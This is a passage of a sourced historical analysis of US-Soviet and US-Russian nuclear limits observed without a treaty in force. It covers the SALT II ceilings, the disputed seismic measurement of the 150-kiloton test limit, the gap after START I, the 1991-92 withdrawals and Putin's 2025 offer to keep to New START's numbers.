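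In August the House took up the annual defence bill, which could bar the Pentagon from spending money on weapons above the limits. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, proposed that the ban apply only when Moscow was complying with every provision of SALT II. The administration had already found several violations, so under his version the ban would probably never have taken effect. The House rejected it by 214 to 199, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 740* (1986). It adopted an amendment by Norman Dicks, a Washington Democrat. On 15 August it voted 247 to 163 against removing that amendment and three other arms amendments from the bill, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 766* (1986).

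The Senate's bill had no binding provision on SALT II (Los Angeles Times, 1986), so negotiators from the two chambers had to settle the difference. They were still negotiating when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to meet at Reykjavik. The White House had already complained that the House bill would undercut "delicate and sensitive" negotiations (Speakes, 1986). Just before the summit, House leaders gave way. Speaker Thomas O'Neill said Congress "cannot sit at the bargaining table in Iceland" (White House news summary, Reagan Library, 1986). In exchange, the administration agreed to ask the Senate to approve two old treaties limiting nuclear tests, and later to open talks on a full test ban (press clipping, Reagan Library).

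The administration's concession did not cover SALT II, and seven weeks later the bomber landed at Carswell. Democrats had dropped the one measure that could have stopped the deployment and had asked for nothing on SALT II in return, and they felt betrayed. "There's a feeling here in the Congress that our advice wasn't taken," Dicks said in the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Press for Arms Pacts*.

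In April 1987 the House tried again, voting 208 to 178 for an emergency spending bill that would have made Reagan return to the limits. On 6 May it adopted a new Dicks amendment by 245 to 181. Voteview's *100th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1987) describes it as a ban on using 1988 funds for weapons over the SALT II limits unless the president could verify that Moscow had exceeded them. The Senate had previously passed only non-binding resolutions, but on 1 October it voted 55 to 44 against setting aside a similar binding amendment from Dale Bumpers of Arkansas.

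Reagan threatened a veto. Both sides had reason to avoid one, since Gorbachev was due in Washington in December and Weinberger, who had resisted any compromise with Congress, was leaving the Pentagon. His successor, Frank Carlucci, worked out a deal privately with the congressional negotiators. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan and Congress Seen Breaking Defense Logjam* (1987) reported that the Navy would retire the Poseidon submarine Andrew Jackson, with its 16 launchers, instead of overhauling it as planned. The Air Force could convert up to 19 more bombers. The net increase of three would let the United States go from 23 over the limit to 26 over. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved* reported that all the terms ran for one year.

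Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the White House had avoided any law ordering it to endorse SALT, while Congress had stopped most of the build-up in launchers for a year. Reagan signed the bill on 4 December. According to a statement in the Reagan Library (1987), its objectionable provisions had been "deleted or modified in an acceptable form".

A ban on spending can do part of what ratification does. It needs only ordinary majorities, so Bumpers's 55 votes, a dozen short of what a treaty needs, were enough to put a ceiling into a bill. A ban would also have bound Reagan in domestic law, unlike his 1982 pledge. But the president can veto a spending bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, which is harder to get than the Senate vote a treaty needs. The House majority of 245 to 181 was well short of that. Because Reagan opposed the ban, Congress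 could get only what he would concede in exchange for the rest of the defence bill, and he conceded one submarine.

The ban also had to be renewed along with the funding, and it could bind only the United States. The Dicks and Bumpers amendments made American restraint conditional on Soviet numbers, but Moscow had made no promise to Congress. Bessmertnykh had already described the Soviet part of an arrangement in which the United States would retire old weapons to make up for new ones and Moscow would stay within the limits. Either amendment would have supplied the American part if it had become law. The retirement of the Andrew Jackson was a small step in that direction, but the United States remained above the ceiling.

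### What the forecasters expected

In the spring of 1985 McFarlane, in *US Interim Restraint Policy*, had asked the CIA to project Soviet forces with and without the ceilings. He had also asked the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs to judge how well the United States could match a Soviet surge. Five intelligence agencies prepared the most detailed surviving projection, the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986), for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that September. The agencies estimated Soviet forces at about 10,000 deployed warheads and bombs.

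| Soviet intercontinental weapons | 1990 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Within SALT II's MIRV ceilings | about 12,000 | 14,000–15,000 |
| Without SALT limits | 12,000–14,000 | 16,000–20,000, if Moscow set out to expand |

For 1990 the analysts therefore saw "little appreciable difference". The larger gap in 1996 depended on Moscow expanding its forces beyond what SALT II allowed. They thought the growth possible within the treaty was already more than enough for reasonable military needs, and that Moscow would not necessarily go further. If it did, they expected it to put MIRVs on a missile of the SS-25's class, keep old MIRVed launchers it would otherwise have dismantled, and probably exceed SALT II's MIRV ceilings in 1987 or 1988.

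They considered the top of the range unlikely because they estimated that, to pass 20,000, the Soviet Union would have had to cut warheads for its other nuclear forces, reduce electricity output from its nuclear plants, or both. Either choice would have hurt the industrial modernization that Gorbachev had put first. The Joint Chiefs had also told them to assume that Moscow saw little chance of new limits, an assumption that proved wrong.

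Both sides in Washington could cite intelligence of this kind. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, Reagan said that without SALT II the Soviets "would not necessarily expand their forces significantly" beyond what was already projected. Bumpers said that even the CIA expected several thousand more Soviet warheads by the mid-1990s without SALT. The two claims are compatible because Reagan was describing what the Soviets would probably do, while Bumpers was describing what they could do if they tried.

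The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* reported a more alarming estimate from the treaty's supporters, who said Moscow could add over 6,000 warheads by loading more onto its SS-18s. Each of the 308 missiles would then carry about 30 warheads instead of ten. Gershwin (1986), a CIA specialist on Soviet weapons, agreed at a Senate hearing before the break that the Soviets could not do this without being detected.

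The Joint Chiefs had said in 1985 that observing the limits would place little burden on American forces for two or three years. The high estimate came from Holmes, a critic, who calculated that staying within SALT II would force the United States to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 MIRVed warheads by 1991, while the Soviet Union would give up 558 missiles, only 112 of them with MIRVs.

### The forces, 1979 to 1990

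The 1979 launcher figures below come from the two governments' declarations, and those for 1990 come from the START I memorandum. The American warhead figures for 1979 and 1986 are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by the number of warheads that type usually carried. They leave out bombs and cruise missiles on bombers.

| | 1979 | 1986 | September 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
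| American delivery vehicles | 2,283 | about 1,900 | 2,246 |
| Soviet delivery vehicles | 2,504 | about 2,500 | 2,500 |
| American MIRVed missile launchers | 1,046 | 1,190 | 1,222 |
| Soviet MIRVed missile launchers | 752 | just under 1,200 | 1,200 |
| American missile warheads | about 7,300 | about 7,700 | 8,210 |
| Soviet missile warheads | 5,000–6,800 | over 9,000 | 9,416 |

The American total of delivery vehicles appears to fall and then rise mainly because the 1979 and 1990 counts included old bombers that the estimate for the mid-1980s left out. The two Soviet warhead figures for 1979 are 5,000, from Reagan's letter, and 6,800, from the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet warheads nearly doubled under SALT II if Reagan's figure is right, and rose by about a third if the Federation's is.

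The Soviet figure for 1990 is too low to compare directly with the forecast, because START I credited one submarine missile, the SS-N-18, with three warheads, although Moscow had declared seven for it in December 1987. At seven, the missile total would be about 10,300. The 162 Soviet bombers carried at least 855 more weapons, so the whole force probably came to somewhat over 11,000. That is a little below the 12,000 that the agencies had expected within SALT II limits and well below the 14,000 they had thought possible without them.

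American growth was also modest. By 1990 the country had about 190 bombers with cruise missiles, which brought its total to roughly 1,410, above the ceiling of 1,320. Returning to the limit would have meant retiring about six more Poseidon submarines. The Navy had already given up six between the end of 1985 and September 1990, including the two that Reagan ordered dismantled in May 1986. Twelve submarines would have carried between 1,500 and 1,900 warheads, so Holmes's estimate of the warheads lost under the ceilings was about right, though roughly half of that loss happened anyway.

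### Did the ceilings matter?

There is good evidence that the ceilings restrained both countries. The United States retired the submarine Sam Rayburn about eight years early, and Soviet conversions to MIRVed land-based missiles stopped two short of the limit. After the United States dropped the ceilings, it exceeded one of them by about 7 per cent within four years. It is harder to say what the Soviet Union would have done without limits, because it never announced that it had dropped them. Its conduct after 1986 shows this only if its December promise did not constrain it.

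Ratification would fairly clearly have required the Soviet Union, which still had 2,500 delivery vehicles in 1990, to cut them to 2,250. But even a ratified SALT II would have expired in 1985, and nobody can know whether the two governments would then have extended it or kept to it informally.

Others concluded that the ceilings mostly matched what each side already planned to build. McFarlane wrote in 1985 that restraint had been "fairly painless to date" for the United States. At the hearing where Gershwin testified, Senator Carl Levin pressed Robert Gates, Gershwin's CIA colleague, to agree that SALT II limited Soviet growth. Gates replied that it did so only if the Soviets planned to exceed the numbers, and that it was "not clear" they did in the near term. The 1986 forecast for 1990 and the actual Soviet force support Gates's view.

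Soviet launcher counts alone cannot show whether the SALT II ceilings restrained Moscow, because planners who expect a ceiling to last design their forces to fit under it. By 1990, a Soviet programme drawn up in the early 1980s to stop at 1,200 MIRVed launchers would look the same as one that had never needed a limit. American papers show that officials in Washington considered the ceilings in their planning and argued over each submarine. Only the equivalent Soviet papers, including any options that officials rejected because of SALT, could distinguish the two cases, but the public record for Moscow consists mostly of launcher counts. A tight economy and the prospect of a new treaty could also have held Soviet numbers down after 1986.

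Reagan argued in 1982 that restraint would protect the talks on reductions. The ceilings may have helped those talks by giving both sides familiar ways of counting. The CIA's annex to the October 1986 study of replacement limits mentions tacit "rules of the road" that had developed over the years and that both sides seemed to understand. But the agencies behind the main study found SALT II's definitions inadequate and did not want to lend them credence in a future treaty.

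The timing offers little support for the idea that American observance of SALT II was needed as a bridge to a new treaty. The START talks opened in June 1982, stopped in November 1983 and resumed in March 1985, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its volume of START documents. They produced no treaty during the four and a half years in which Reagan's pledge was in force. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991, more than four and a half years after the United States broke the SALT II limit. The new treaty capped each side at 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, counted by the treaty's rules.

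Soviet observance may have mattered more. Bessmertnykh had warned that it would be hard to build agreements on the "shaky ground of uncertainty" that the American decision would create. The negotiators did reach agreements, but while they worked, the Soviet MIRVed force stayed at about the level SALT II would have held it to. If Moscow had responded to the 131st bomber by building toward 16,000 warheads, the Senate and the Pentagon would probably have found reductions much harder to accept.

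## Other limits observed without a treaty in force, 1976–2011

While officials in Washington argued over SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union also observed a limit on the size of nuclear tests, under another treaty that neither had ratified. This lasted more than 14 years, until the treaty entered into force in 1990. In 1991 and 1992 they withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons on the basis of presidential announcements. From December 2009, the United States and Russia went 14 months between treaties on long-range forces.

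### The 150-kiloton ceiling

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It barred underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), what seismologists could measure had little influence on the limit. The head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer before the Soviet side replied, because Defence Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150.

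The ceiling also took effect late, on 31 March 1976, to allow time for a companion treaty on explosions for excavation and other peaceful purposes. Both sides used the interval to test larger weapons. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that by 1976 the United States had enough data to certify the yields of the MX and Trident II warheads and a new bomb. The Soviet Union set off several explosions of 500 kilotons or more.

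President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, each government separately announced that year that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit pending ratification. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments had already agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations.

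Carter and Reagan then left the treaty unratified for opposite reasons. Carter wanted a complete test ban, and his administration feared that opponents in the Senate would block one by attaching conditions to the smaller treaty. Reagan's administration opposed a complete ban and, in van der Vink and Paine's account, saw early ratification as a step towards one. Publicly, it objected that the United States could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

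### Measuring an explosion from abroad

Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can record the waves from an underground explosion. In the 1970s American analysts relied on P waves, the compressions that arrive first. They measured the largest swing in the first few seconds, divided it by the duration of one wave cycle, took the logarithm and corrected for distance. They averaged the results from many stations to get the explosion's magnitude, then converted it into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known yield.

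The analysts had fitted that formula to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that carries the waves well, so an explosion of the same size looks larger there. The Americans knew of the problem by 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

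The size of the effect is clear from Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, fitted this relation for part of the Kazakh site:

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Sykes put the difference from Nevada at 0.35 magnitude units. On these figures, a 150-kiloton test registers about 6.2 in Kazakhstan and about 5.85 in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a reading of 6.2 without correction would estimate the yield at about 420 kilotons. With half the necessary correction, the estimate would still be about 250 kilotons.

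When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its yield estimates needed to be corrected downward, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The American government applied this smaller correction. It was a reasonable precaution for planners who wanted to know how powerful a Soviet weapon might be, but a bad rule for judging violations, because it made tests just under the limit appear to exceed it.

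The Reagan administration's reports to Congress called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) made a similar accusation. Reagan's directive of February 1987, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, let the finding stand while officials were still reviewing how they estimated yields. It also described the limit as a legal obligation, although neither country had ratified the treaty. The case for a legal obligation was stronger here than for most of SALT II's ceilings, because a nuclear test, like a missile's flight test, cannot be undone.

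Apart from the geological error, any single measurement was imprecise. Officials rated the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. A government planning to cheat also could not rely on the error to hide a violation, since it might just as easily make the test look bigger.

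The Nixon and Ford administrations had knowingly accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty. They reasoned that the United States would notice repeated large tests, and that one undetected test over the limit would bring Moscow little military benefit. Seismologists later learned to use other kinds of wave alongside P waves. Averaging two independent estimates, each accurate to a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6.

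### What the reviews found

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All of the estimates, Soviet and American, fell within the scatter expected from tests of 150 kilotons or less. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the charges of Soviet cheating to a failure to allow properly for geology.

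Sykes later combined two types of seismic wave to estimate yields, and put five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 above the 150-kiloton limit, at 157 to 170 kilotons. All five estimates were close enough to the limit to be consistent with observance, though the method could not rule out an excess of 10 per cent or less. Sykes also found that the Soviet Union had conducted no tests between 120 and 400 kilotons from mid-1973 until June 1979. If that is right, the first tests that the Air Force reported as over the limit, in 1976, were probably below 120 kilotons.

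These reviewers were not independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel and Evernden took part in its workshops. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But Livermore, which designed warheads, told the Senate in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the threshold.

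The failure to ratify had prolonged the dispute. The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past or new tests for each geologically distinct testing area, which would have allowed analysts to correct their formulas. This exchange was due on ratification, and the governments did not exchange yields until June 1988. Meanwhile, senators hesitated to approve the treaty because the yields were uncertain. The exchange would not have satisfied everyone, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's figures.

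Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushes it. The method requires the host country's cooperation and cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded those limitations as virtues, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. In a joint trial in Nevada that year, CORRTEX measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140, the planned yield. The State Department said that the test conformed to the 150-kiloton limit. Given CORRTEX's 30 per cent margin of error, the department may well have been right, but it had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

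In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols that provided for CORRTEX measurements of tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

### The gap after START I

START I expired on 5 December 2009, a date the two governments had known for 15 years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2010), the George W. Bush administration would have been willing to extend some of the treaty's monitoring informally. President Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, agreed in April 2009 to negotiate a successor, New START, but their negotiators did not finish it in time.

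The White House's *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America* (2009), issued by the two presidents on 4 December, committed them "as a matter of principle" to keep working together "in the spirit of the START Treaty". It said they firmly intended to bring a new treaty into force as soon as possible, but did not mention any ceiling or inspection. The same day Obama's spokesman, Robert Gibbs, told reporters that "what's in place now will continue", and the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *START pact to be extended indefinitely as talks continue* (2009) reported that the old treaty would stay in force.

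START I expired in 2009, and its inspections stopped. About 20 Americans had been monitoring Russia's main missile factory, at Votkinsk in the Urals region. They left on the day the two countries issued a statement on upholding the treaty's "spirit". The United States had asked to keep them there and Russia had refused, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* noted that Russia had no equivalent monitors in the United States. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, had proposed a law requiring the administration to negotiate a temporary extension of some inspections, including those at Votkinsk. The administration replied that it would prepare a transition document without legislation.

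Pikayev (2010), in *START Follow on Treaty*, read the presidents' wording as a decision to make no specific political or legal commitment. If that reading is right, the period after START I is weak evidence about whether countries observe limits without a treaty in force, because neither side had promised to observe a number. The 2002 Moscow Treaty still required both countries to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, but not until 2012, and it relied on START I for verification.

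Pikayev did see one possible sign of restraint, involving Russia's RS-24, a land-based missile with several warheads. Critics called it a version of the single-warhead Topol-M, and START I barred a side from deploying an existing missile with more warheads than the maximum originally tested. Russian media expected the first RS-24s to enter service in December 2009, just as the rule lapsed. The defence ministry announced new Topol-Ms that November but did not mention the RS-24. Pikayev suggested that Moscow might have held it back to avoid upsetting the talks, though funding or technical problems could also explain the delay. He was writing six weeks into the gap and could not say how long any restraint would last.

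The Americans felt the loss of inspections more than the loss of the ceilings. The State Department speech *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia* quoted General Kevin Chilton, head of US Strategic Command, as warning that without New START the military would have to rely on "worst-case analyses" of its own needs. Some Russian analysts privately thought that less openness suited Russia, because the weaker side's missiles are safer if the stronger side knows less about them.

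Obama and Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, and from then on both countries had a signatory's duty not to defeat its purpose. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to *New START Treaty*, a reference page by the Washington research organisation NTI. That was 14 months after START I expired.

### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, take nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear bombs by about two thirds. Some of the naval weapons would go into "central storage". Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. Boris Yeltsin repeated them for Russia in January 1992, with a somewhat deeper cut in air-launched weapons.

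Bush acted this way largely for speed. The Soviet Union was breaking apart after a failed coup, and both governments worried about who would control weapons scattered across its republics. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, nationalists in Azerbaijan tried and failed to seize some of these weapons. Gorbachev also proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but Washington was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

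In the announcements, the two governments promised cuts as shares of stockpiles whose size neither had declared, and they set up no inspections. They also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. The Americans meant depots far from the bases that held the missiles, ships and aircraft. The Russians meant any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear custody department, including some at naval bases. Under the Russian definition, a warhead could be taken off a ship and stay in the same port. From 1997 Russia and NATO told each other what percentage of their weapons they had cut, but they stopped after the Kosovo war of 1999.

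The United States finished in 2003, five years late, largely because money and dismantling capacity were limited. At a diplomatic meeting in 2004, Russia said it had cut Soviet short-range weapons by 75 per cent and was "almost" done. Six months later its foreign ministry called the pledges a "goodwill" gesture and said Russia no longer considered itself bound. Yet the cuts seem to have continued. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, head of the custody department, said Russia had finished destroying its ground-launched warheads and had exceeded the 64 per cent that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised. He added that Russia could return nuclear weapons to its ships if necessary. In 2018 the foreign ministry declared the initiatives "fully relevant".

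Sokov and Potter judge the episode a success because it removed at least 25,000 weapons, more than any treaty had. NTI puts the number withdrawn at perhaps 17,000. The difference may come partly from what each source counted, and without declared starting figures nobody outside the two governments can resolve it. The best unofficial estimate of the Soviet stock in 1991 is almost 22,000, so a 75 per cent cut would have left Russia with more than 5,000, including weapons awaiting dismantlement. There is good reason to believe Russia made very large cuts, but no way to confirm that it completed them in every category.

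### What the three cases have in common

| | 150-kiloton limit | Gap after START I | Short-range withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor under negotiation | A full test ban under Carter; new verification rules from 1987 | New START, signed four months after the gap began | None |
| Checks from outside | Seismic stations, with a margin of error | Satellites for launchers; no inspections | Almost none for stored warheads |
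| Cost in weapons | Little | Possibly a short delay to one Russian missile | Many weapons, few of which the armed forces wanted |

Talks may help an informal limit last, but they are not essential. Sokov (2026) observes in *End of New START* that when Moscow and Washington went without an arms treaty before, they were negotiating a successor. That was true in 2009, and it gave both sides a reason not to provoke each other. But both sides kept to the test limit through the early and mid-1980s with no talks under way on that treaty, and the withdrawals of short-range weapons continued for over a decade with no successor in prospect.

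Outside checks did not prevent accusations. The United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the test limit for longer than it argued about central storage, even though it could measure the tests but not observe the storage. But the seismic records survived, so researchers could reanalyse them with better methods and find the likely source of the error. No comparable record exists for the short-range warheads, so doubts about Russia's promised cuts have persisted.

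None of the three limits is known to have kept either side from having a weapon it badly wanted. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, wrote that MIRVs had greatly reduced the need for very large tests, and both countries had tested their next generation of large warheads before the ceiling applied. The ceiling still affected testing. Many Soviet and American tests clustered just below 150 kilotons, and the Americans tested some strategic warheads at reduced yield to stay under it. In 1991 the Joint Chiefs had offered Bush a deeper cut, the elimination of all short-range naval weapons, but Pentagon civilians insisted on keeping cruise-missile warheads in storage.

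In August 1985 the Soviet Union adopted a stricter limit by stopping all nuclear testing, and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration, which wanted to go on developing new warheads, refused. The Soviet Union resumed testing after 19 months, and both countries continued to observe the 150-kiloton limit.

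## New START's numbers and the offer to keep them, 2023 to February 2026

New START remained in force until 5 February 2026, but for its last three years the United States and Russia observed little of it except the numerical limits. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States then withheld most of the information it had been giving Russia. Both governments said they would still keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired, and President Trump had to decide whether to do the same.

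### Three ceilings and how to check them

The treaty gave both sides until 5 February 2018 to meet its central limits.

| Central limit | Number | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | Every warhead on a deployed land-based or submarine missile, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber |
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 700 | Deployed land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |
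| Launchers in all | 800 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not |

The limit of 800 restricted how many empty silos, empty submarine tubes and idle bombers a side could keep for a quick expansion.

The warhead limit was the hardest to check. SALT II counted by missile type, which let analysts work from satellite pictures and flight tests, but New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. A side could get under the ceiling by removing warheads and leaving the missile in its silo, and satellites could not detect the warheads' removal or return. For bombers, the negotiators settled for counting each as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

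The two sides therefore had to tell each other what they had and let inspectors check a sample. Under the rules described in the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each government declared its deployed warheads twice a year, with separate totals for land-based missiles, submarine missiles and each base. It also notified the other when a missile entered or left service. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, according to a State Department briefing. During some of them, the hosts stated how many warheads were on each deployed missile at a base, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, but the number had to be evident. Inspectors could check no more than ten missiles a year in this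 way, but a government that understated its warheads could not know which missiles they would choose.

New START was to last ten years, with an option to extend it once by up to five. Trump tried and failed in his first term to replace it with a three-way pact that included China. The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2021, about two weeks after President Biden took office, and Biden and Putin agreed to extend it by the full five years. Sokov thought a further extension would probably have required ratifying the treaty again, which he expected Russia's parliament to approve much more readily than the US Senate.

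### How the checks ended

The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022, but in August Russia refused to accept an American inspection. Russia complained that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms.

On 21 February 2023, a year into the invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed American hostility and missile defences, as well as Ukrainian attacks on Russian bases covered by the treaty. It said Washington had assisted those attacks. It also accused the United States of removing more than 100 weapons from the count by renaming them or converting them in ways Russia could not reliably verify. But it promised to "strictly comply with the quantitative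 restrictions" for as long as the treaty lasted, and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

New START has no clause on suspension, and the State Department called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Sokov reports that Moscow relied on Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That article covers only the consequences of a valid suspension, including a duty not to obstruct the treaty's resumption. Other articles set out the grounds for suspending a treaty without the other side's consent, and Russia's foreign ministry invoked two of those grounds when it accused Washington of a "material breach" and cited "a fundamental change of circumstances".

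The United States responded in two steps, described in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). In March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its half-yearly data, the United States withheld its own. From 1 June it also stopped notifying Russia of changes in the status and location of its missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the standing clearances for their aircraft, and said it would provide no flight-test data. The department called these steps lawful countermeasures, which in international law are actions that would normally breach an obligation but that a state may take to push another state back into compliance.

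The United States said it would still abide by the central limits, and in May 2023 it published its own totals although Russia was no longer supplying any. It also kept giving notice of missile launches and major exercises under the separate agreements. Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reported that in the summer Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, repeated the promise to abide by the limits, and that Russian officials had refused to change their position when the two sides met in late May.

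### What Washington could still confirm

American satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, judged that without the treaty's inspections each side could check the limits of 700 and 800 with fairly high confidence, but that the warhead limit was harder to check.

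In the last exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550, according to the Arms Control Association. The State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout that year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant.

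The State Department's report covering 2024 was slightly less reassuring. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have slightly exceeded it at times. It called this a serious compliance concern, though not a threat to American national security. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists noted that successive reports after the suspension had ruled out any large-scale breach.

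A force that close to its ceiling can exceed it during routine maintenance. When a submarine enters a long overhaul, the warheads on its missiles leave the count, and when another returns to service, its warheads are added. American analysts had tracked these changes through Russian notifications, starting from a total that Moscow had declared. Without the notifications or a declared total, they had to estimate. The department conceded that resuming inspections and data exchanges would not have removed all the uncertainty. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the numbers but declined to discuss American doubts.

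Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American team that negotiated New START, was more confident. In *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment*, Gottemoeller (2026) argued that Russia had stayed within all three limits and that the United States had "been able to confirm the deployments" with its own satellites and sensors. That is a fair account of the launchers, but the State Department had made a weaker claim about warheads, that it could rule out a breakout but not a small excess. The Senate had required the department's annual reports when it approved the treaty, and NTI points out that this requirement ended when the treaty did.

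### Putin's offer

Putin made the offer on 22 September 2025, in opening remarks to Russia's Security Council. According to the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025), he said Russia was prepared to continue observing "the treaty's central quantitative restrictions" for one year after 5 February 2026, and would then decide whether to keep up "these voluntary self-limitations". He said the arrangement would be feasible only if Washington acted "in a similar spirit" and did nothing to upset the balance of deterrence.

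Putin did not offer inspections, data or notifications. Sokov describes the proposal as covering New START's qualitative limits too, but Putin spoke only of the quantitative ones.

Putin's offer also depended on American conduct that New START's three ceilings did not cover. He told his officials to watch American plans for missile defence, above all preparations to put interceptors in space, and said that such steps could nullify Russia's efforts. None of the ceilings limits interceptors, so the United States could have stayed under all three and still given Moscow a reason to stop observing them. The conditions Reagan set in 1985 had likewise let Washington fault Moscow for conduct that SALT II permitted. In the same remarks, Putin mentioned that Russia had just ended another form of restraint, its unilateral moratorium on deploying short- and intermediate-range missiles on land, and he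 blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia.

Putin also said that both countries had been "voluntarily observing" the limits since 2023. Washington considered the suspension void, so in its view Russia was legally required to stay under 1,550 warheads and was not doing so voluntarily. Sokov argues that suspension frees a party from inspections and data exchanges but not from the numerical limits. Russia's conduct cannot show who is right, because staying under the limits was consistent with all three views. Under all three views, the legal duty ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin was proposing that both countries continue to observe the limits voluntarily after that, as he said they already did.

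Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters that Putin had not arranged the offer with Washington beforehand (TASS, *Putin did not pre-notify Trump about New START extension*). Liang (2025) pointed out in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* that Putin had not asked for an agreement, or even an American announcement, before Russia would begin observing the limits. A month later Vorontsov (2025), a Russian diplomat at the United Nations, stretched the period slightly. He said in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that the two sides could keep to the limits "at least for one year" and use the time to prepare for a dialogue on strategic weapons.

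### Four months without a reply

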